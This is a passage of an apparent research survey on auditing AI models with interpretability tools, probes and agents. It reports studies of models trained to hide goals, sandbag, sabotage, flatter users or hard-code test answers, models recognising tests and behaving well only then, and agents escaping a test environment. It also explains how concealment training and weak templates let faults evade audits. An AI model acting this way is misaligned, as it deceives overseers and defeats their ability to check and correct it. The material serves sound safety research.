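| Proposed circuit | Correct on every input? | Output when X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
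|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the original test perfectly, so confirming that A is the circuit doesn't rule out B. Testing more inputs can't help, because all three give the right output for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since A alone and B alone are equally simple and neither describes the whole network.

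Statisticians call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one compatible with the available kind of evidence. Here, forcing one component at a time makes the correct circuit identifiable. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If either of two pathways were enough to make a model deceive, an auditor could correctly confirm that the first was sufficient, remove it, and find that the model deceived as often as before.

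In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations of networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit as a series of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that could implement them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

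As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, but no network in the size comparison had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't narrow the interpretations to one.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there were very few ways to test each explanation. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

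### How a flexible method can match any algorithm

Interventions are also weak evidence if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing where to intervene. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and identifies the part of the activations that is supposed to hold it. They replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the right part, they train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates.

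*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, a perfect one exists for essentially any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few assumptions, including that different inputs never produce identical activations. The result doesn't guarantee that researchers can find the map from limited data.

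In the experiments, a flexible map between a model's internals and a proposed algorithm could often make the two match, even when the model couldn't do the task. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the names appear in the same order both times. When the map was an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm matched Pythia-410M almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The match was measured on examples that weren't used to train the map, so memorisation doesn't explain it.

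Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes it possible to fail the test, but the auditor has to choose the restriction beforehand. A linear test may also miss a mechanism that the model represents nonlinearly. The Monte Carlo test can reveal when a map is too flexible, because the p-value is 1 if every null model also scores 100%.

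### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), an early attempt to test circuits formally, examined six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained networks.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. The minimality test looks for connections that matter no more than ones added at random.

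| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three tests assume that the circuit is good unless there is enough evidence against it, so a test with too little data would pass nearly every circuit. This makes a failure more informative than a pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a bad circuit.

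The researchers also compared the circuits with random ones, a much easier test that a circuit can pass even if it includes many unnecessary parts. The circuits for indirect objects and later years reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Yet they could remove about 20% of the connections from the first circuit and 50% from the second with little effect.

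The scoring rule can also make the test of a circuit too easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compares two common rules. The strict rule keeps only the connections that the circuit search selected, while the lenient rule keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Switching to the lenient rule raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

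### How much circuits vary with data and settings

Researchers usually report a single circuit for each task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automated circuit searches on three models and three tasks, each time drawing a new sample of prompts from the original set. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 with resampled prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

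Changing the search settings could matter more. For one task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, different settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. Some of the instability comes from small samples and approximations, which more data and better methods could reduce. A lack of identifiability means that several circuits fit equally well, and this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

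That standard is harsh for small circuits. Two circuits with six connections each have an overlap of only 0.71 if they share five. Many of the circuits in the study were also poor explanations of the model. Those from the resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so some of their variation may come from the search failing to find a good circuit rather than from the existence of many good ones.

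*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much the choice of settings affects the conclusions a reader would draw. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published software. The combinations differed in the search method, the way of removing connections, the evaluation metric and four other choices. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

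About half of the combinations of settings, 7,561, produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The circuits were mainly in the early layers in 48% of cases and mainly in the late layers in 44%. An auditor hoping to confirm either location could therefore have found thousands of defensible combinations that placed the circuit there.

The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1%. Pairs of the smallest and largest sizes make up 18% of the comparisons. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their location, the statements differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, at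 38.2%, so the search results carry information. The study covers only one model and one task.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy part of a sequence, varying whether the sequences contained common or rare words. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped slightly less than circuits extracted repeatedly for the same frequency, which might suggest that the models process rare words differently.

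To check, the researchers took the connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band and added them to the core that all the circuits shared. The accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band, so the supposedly specialised connections were largely general-purpose.

Two further checks make this negative result more convincing. The researchers calculated that their test had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also trained small networks to follow two different rules, confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and found that their method detected the difference.

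Mahale reached a different conclusion about function, because his circuits agreed on which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance. This may be partly because he included circuits from many settings, and the smallest were right only about half the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and one threshold for each model, and their circuits recovered most of the model's accuracy. But even Mahale's large, accurate circuits agreed at a rate close to chance, so circuit quality can't be the whole explanation.

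### What to fix before the test

Disagreements of this kind are hard to resolve afterwards. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

An auditor who wants to confirm a deception signature should therefore fix more than the direction, the answers to compare and the cut-off. The plan should also specify:

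- the form the explanation may take, such as a linear map or a circuit below a certain size
- any interventions
- the null models and how many to use
- the rival explanations that the test is meant to exclude, with the result each predicts
- the settings of the method, or the range of settings over which the result has to hold

Mahale's study shows how strict such a plan can be. He published his analysis plan and decision thresholds before the main run, and drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes so that he couldn't present either as a surprise. He also kept a dated record of every later change, noting whether he had already seen the result it affected.

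Even a planned test can be easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that researchers can still choose a question that favours the explanation they prefer. It recommends disclosure so that readers can see, for example, that the researchers considered only a few candidate explanations. It also recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

The paper also states that its framework is not meant for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. An auditor reading through SAE features can note a suspicious one without building 100 null models or fixing the settings in advance. The requirements apply once the auditor presents that feature as a finding.

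## Audits of models with planted faults

An auditor who presents a finding either suspected it from the start or came across it in a search. Researchers can compare these two cases in experiments with planted faults, because they choose how much to tell the auditor beforehand.

### Spurious signals in image classifiers

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind on image classifiers. They planted *spurious signals*, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to the task. For example, a network that estimates bone age from X-rays of children's hands might learn to rely on a hospital's tag in the image.

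The researchers used three signals: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added each signal to the training images of a single class, such as X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. To check whether the network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images into the planted class, and as normal if every signal moved fewer than 10%.

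They then tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces saliency maps of an image. Concept activation measures how much the output depends on a concept the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the output.

For feature attribution, the researchers scored how similar two explanations looked, where 1 is a perfect match. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods when the planted signal was the tag.

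| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty network's explanation of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| False alarm: normal network's explanation of a tagged image, compared with the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Cause for concern: the two networks' explanations of an untagged image, compared with each other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

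The attribution methods highlighted the tag both in faulty networks and in normal networks that ignored it. On dog breeds, the simplest method's highlights matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A user who suspected the tag would have seen apparent confirmation in either case.

The cause-for-concern measure simulates a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it. If the two networks' explanations are very similar, nothing alerts the user to the fault. The paper concludes that attribution doesn't reveal an unknown tag, but this measure only partly supports that conclusion. Three of the four methods gave scores between 0.32 and 0.42, so the explanations differed. But a real user has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks might differ just as much.

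Concept activation gave clearer results. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them and gave no false alarms on normal networks, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. If the planted signal wasn't among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts didn't differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. Training-point ranking could also expose a signal, but only if the user chose an image that contained it.

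The researchers then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier using these explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only one of two groups knew about the possible spurious signals. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told | Normal, not told | Normal, told |
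|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and had concept activation rejected the faulty classifier. Explanations made the uninformed group more cautious. Their median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training-point rankings gave the normal classifier the same rating. Knowing what to suspect therefore helped only when people also had a tool that tested for it directly.

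### Anthropic's three auditing agents

A person can attempt an audit like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time, so researchers can repeat the audit and measure a success rate. Anthropic tested the agents it built in 2025 this way, giving each a different task.

| Agent's task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a model with a hidden goal | Identifying the goal | 13% of runs |
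| The same, with many agents' findings pooled | Identifying the goal | 42% of runs |
| Build a test for a specified behaviour | The test separates models with and without the behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Look for any concerning behaviour | Bringing out the planted behaviour | 7 of 10 behaviours |

In the hidden-goal game, the investigator agent had to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to hide. Anthropic had previously given teams of human researchers the same challenge. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic found that interpretability and training-data search were the key tools for winning.

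The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic reduced this problem by running many agents in parallel and having another layer of the system combine their findings. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of ten runs found the goal. But someone would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right, so pooling helps less than this calculation suggests.

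The 13% and 88% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show how much naming the behaviour in advance helps. The 13% comes from a single hidden goal, so it reflects how hard that goal was to find as well as how open the question was. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, which may make the result unrepresentative of other audits.

The test-building agent had to work out how to measure the fault but did not have to identify it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, so its success rate depended on the mix of behaviours tested.

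The figure of 7 out of 10 is a count of behaviours rather than runs, and with so few behaviours a 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. The figure also leaves out the work of ruling out false leads, since a person had to review the many transcripts that the agent flagged.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Bloom*, because they tested for ten behaviours described in Anthropic's work on these agents. Their tool takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and has a language model score each conversation from 1 to 10. They gave a Claude model hidden instructions to show each behaviour and compared it with the same model without the instructions, using 50 conversations for each.

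The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, because the model promoted itself about as often without the instructions. Nine out of ten with a named behaviour is better than seven out of ten without one, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues recommend using both approaches in sequence. Petri, an open-source agent that holds probing conversations with a model, first searches broadly. Once it finds an example of a behaviour, Bloom measures how common that behaviour is. The same separation of searching from confirming protects a statistical test, and here new conversations serve as the fresh data. Both tools study a model's answers, however, so their results don't show how well auditors could search or test its internals.

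### AuditBench: 14 hidden behaviours and 13 sets of tools

AuditBench compares tools that use a model's internals with tools that use only its answers. Its 56 main models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. To plant the behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To teach the models to conceal the behaviour, they trained half of them on answers that did not reveal it and the rest with a more effective method that also penalised confessions.

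The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable agent might do better. It ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It was told that the model had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know that there was a planted behaviour to find.

| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
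| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer. Each can bring out information that the model avoids giving in an ordinary conversation.

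These tools helped only when a second language model generated a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts and returned all the answers at once. An agent that had to write each prompt itself did no better than one that could only chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues first reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone. The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, for which they retrained some of the models after finding an error in the training data.

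Chat alone reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user, because the models showed these behaviours in most conversations. It rarely revealed a behaviour that appeared only in a particular context, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

User sampling with generated prompts worked in that case. The models often wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then checked whether the models treated such users differently. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. None of the tools that used the models' internals helped.

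There were five such tools. One listed the SAE features that were active on 50 general prompts, and another, the *logit lens*, converted the activations at a middle layer into the words they would predict. A third used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two added a direction to the activations that was meant to make the model either more honest or more likely to confess.

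These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, the models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from conversations and received the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

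The models that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. For these models, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of a future model, so an average over all 56 models isn't a forecast of how an audit would perform in practice.

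### Why evidence often didn't lead to the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a language model a tool's output and the true behaviour, and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. This is easier than working out the behaviour from the output alone. A tool could therefore produce relevant evidence and still fail to help an agent that didn't know what to look for.

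When a tool did help, it narrowed the search enough for the agent to ask the right questions. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, which raised the count to eight. But the researchers had used this model to tune the SAE tool's filters, so the tool may help less on a new model. Other tools also improved on chat alone, including the activation oracle, with which the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs.

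In other cases the agent had a useful tool but made little use of it. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it could use prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract agents. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries almost never raised. As a result, the agents with summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

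Honesty steering caused false findings more directly. Models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. A tool that makes models report more of their own faults is useful only if it increases true reports more than false ones.

Even clear evidence sometimes led to the wrong hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The feature could simply have meant that the model was good at programming, but an auditor who already suspected this cheating would have known which problem to set.

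Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this escalation directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please the user.

The researchers combined a search with a specific test when they checked their models for behaviours they hadn't planted. A language model scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and flagged several such behaviours, but only one reappeared reliably when the researchers sampled new answers: some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply.

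Once the researchers had named this behaviour, they could build a classifier for it. It flagged 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from models with the stronger concealment training. This led them to an error in the training data: on average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Correcting the error reduced the behaviour from 66.3% to 0.6% of answers in the worst-affected model. The scan's other leads reappeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new answers.

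### Known suspicions: sandbagging and sabotage

The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) were told what to suspect, whereas AuditBench's agent had to discover what was wrong. The UK AI Security Institute led the study, which set a red team against a blue team, each with three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on some tests. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and the affected tests.

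To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, assign each benign model at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence. It could compare the five models with a weaker model it knew was benign.

In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. It flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones, so it classified one of the five models correctly. Only 25% of the models it flagged were sandbagging, compared with 40% of all five.

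In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, so at least two of the three benign models must have remained misclassified.

Five models are too few to support the paper's description of this result as worse than chance, since guessing by coin flip would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate error rates from one blue team and so few models. The result does show that a skilled team with a specific suspicion and several weeks of work can still be wrong about most of the models.

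Deception probes did better than reading the models' answers. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false positives. The team found the scores hard to trust because it had no good way to calibrate them for these models. Calibration was also a problem for the lie-detection probe that caught none of the lies with a cut-off set on ordinary answers.

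Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure accurately what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, since they can give every model the same training before the test.

The blue team's hypothesis was specific only in naming the fault. The auditors didn't know which tests it affected or what it would look like in the activations. They also had no suitable null model. They needed a known benign model with similar training to learn which suspicious results to expect without sandbagging, but their benign model was simply weaker. Finally, they faced people who were trying to defeat them.

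Auditors did much better when nobody had trained the models to hide the fault. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to examine the results, a job he also does in Anthropic's real audits. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

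The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it assessed individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of assessments. If 1% of conversations scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, for example, the average would rise by only 0.08. The benign models also behaved erratically at times, which made such a small increase impossible to notice. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

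This test was also easy because the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions openly and sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues warn that sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to detect. The auditor knew the name of the fault in both experiments, so their different results suggest that concealment and the choice of benign models can matter more than whether the auditor has a specific suspicion.

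### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Deciding whether a model is sandbagging requires considering its behaviour across many tests. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked the much narrower question of whether one specified change to a prompt would change one specified behaviour. They studied behaviours that nobody had planted.

The CHIVE system samples 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. One AI model flags unexpected behaviour in the answers. An AI agent then looks for the cause by editing the prompt, sampling new answers and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

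In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short function called randomNum, which takes two numbers labelled "max" and "min". The model usually gave the range of return values as 2 to 9 instead of the correct 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the labels were misleading the model and changed them to "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30, a difference of about 6.5 standard errors.

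The right experiment settled this specific hypothesis about behaviour with 60 answers. A complete investigation, with ten or more such edits, cost about $2 in AI fees. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test whether interpretability tools could predict an experiment's outcome without running it.

They turned the edits into claims, which counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 points or less. The false claims were also plausible, because the agent had thought them worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

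In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were SAEs, activation oracles and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted faults.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

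The tools did affect the answers. For the function with misleading labels, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the right cause. But other outputs were misleading or missed the relevant information, which cancelled out the gains.

The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never a causal link between them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder stated such a link only 0.6% of the time. Opus 4.8 therefore had to infer a cause from concepts that appeared together. Probes and SAE features have the same limitation, since finding an association does not show that the model uses the concept.

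The same tools worked on planted faults partly because narrow training often leaves a concept in a model's activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. But in CHIVE's cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. Success rates on planted faults may therefore overstate how much these tools help with faults that arise naturally.

CHIVE has its own limits as a test. The researchers didn't let the tools alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment itself. They also chose behaviours with a clear cause that a simple edit could isolate. Some of the outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation for the tools to detect.

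The two studies appear to disagree about which step of an audit is hard. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard step is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that checking one is easy. Karvonen and colleagues argue that language models can often guess the cause of an odd behaviour, so choosing between the guesses is the more useful skill.

One study examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, received a description of each behaviour but not its cause. For every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

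Four cases are weak evidence, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. But the two conclusions are compatible, because AuditBench's agent had to discover which behaviour to explain, whereas these models were given a description of the behaviour and had to find only its cause.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually produce an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. An auditor who can edit the prompt could test them all. This requires more answers than testing 100 SAE features, because every feature can be tested on the same set of answers, while each edit requires a new set. With 30 answers per edit, testing 100 guesses would take 3,000 answers. An effect as large as the one in the randomNum case would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

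Auditors most want interpretability tools for questions that no simple edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test but didn't say so. Anthropic uses similar tools for these questions when it assesses new models. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from such tools only as suggestive evidence, and reporting what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone.

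## What a targeted audit misses

An auditor may test a list of named hypotheses about a model and get only negative results. How much these results should reassure the developer depends on the power of the tests and on *coverage*, the share of possible serious faults, weighted by probability, that the list includes.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 10,000 models each have a 10% chance of having a serious fault. If a model has one, there is a 60% chance that it is on the auditor's list. The tests detect a listed fault 90% of the time, and together they raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

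About 1,000 of the models have a serious fault. In 600 of them the fault is on the list, and the tests miss 60. The other 400 have faults that no test covers, so they fail only if there is a false alarm, and 380 pass. Of the 9,000 sound models, 8,550 pass. So 440 of the 8,990 models that pass, or 4.9%, have a serious fault, which is about half the 10% rate before testing.

In general, if π is the prior probability of a fault, c the coverage and α the false alarm rate, a faulty model passes with probability:

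m = c × (1 − power) + (1 − c) × (1 − α)

The risk that remains after a clean result is:

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − α))

| Coverage | Power | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 100% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 2.1% |

Perfect tests would lower the risk that a passing model is faulty only from 4.9% to 4.3%, because 380 of the 440 faulty models that pass have a fault that isn't on the list. Raising the list's coverage to 90% would lower the risk to 2.1%, even if the tests were no more accurate. An alarm is much more informative than a pass, since 55% of the models that set one off (560 of 1,010) are faulty.

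The auditor can measure power with planted faults or simulated signals, but test results contain almost no information about coverage. A fault that no test looks for affects the results only by chance, so the same clean result could leave a risk of 2.1% or 7.5%, depending on coverage.

Indirect evidence helps a little. An auditor could check how many serious faults in earlier models would have been on the list, but this counts only the faults that somebody found. Two teams could also write separate lists and compare them. A small overlap would suggest that many faults are on neither list, but a large overlap might only mean that both teams had read the same papers.

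Sometimes the developer limits what an audit can cover. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved.

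### Four ways to miss a fault

A targeted audit can miss a fault that isn't on its list. It can also miss a listed fault if the model represents the fault differently from the template, if the fault appears only on inputs that nobody tested, or if it leaves several weak signs that each fall below the cut-off. The 90% power in the example applies only to signals like the ones the auditor used to measure that power.

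A targeted audit can miss a fault that people have already thought of if none of its tests covers it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no deployment test tracked it. These were tests of the model's behaviour, but a set of probes without one for sycophancy would have had the same gap.

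**A targeted audit can look for the right property with the wrong template.** A deception probe can rank lies below honest answers when the model denies knowing something hazardous. Al Zami and colleagues tried to fix this with a template from earlier work, which takes a model's average activations while it plays eight deceptive characters and subtracts the average for seven honest ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, this template also ranked the lies below honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.148 at layer 20. The deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed, whereas 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Adding four characters who deny what they know, along with six honest counterparts, improved the ranking, but the new template responded mainly to the words of a denial, whether or not it was true.

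The researchers then built a template from the definition of this kind of lie. They used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question, so the average difference in activations couldn't come from the wording of the reply. This template separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Even a carefully reasoned template may therefore not work on another model.

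An average over several kinds of deception can hide such a gap. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.98 on a larger one, but these figures pool lies the model was told to tell with lies it told unprompted. The detector was poor at catching the unprompted lies, though some were so subtle that it is debatable whether they should be labeled deceptive. In one case, the deceptive answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful answer, and the detector scored the two within 0.01 of each other.

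A targeted audit can miss behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody tested. For example, a model may behave well during an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Neel Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, which made the test results more meaningful.

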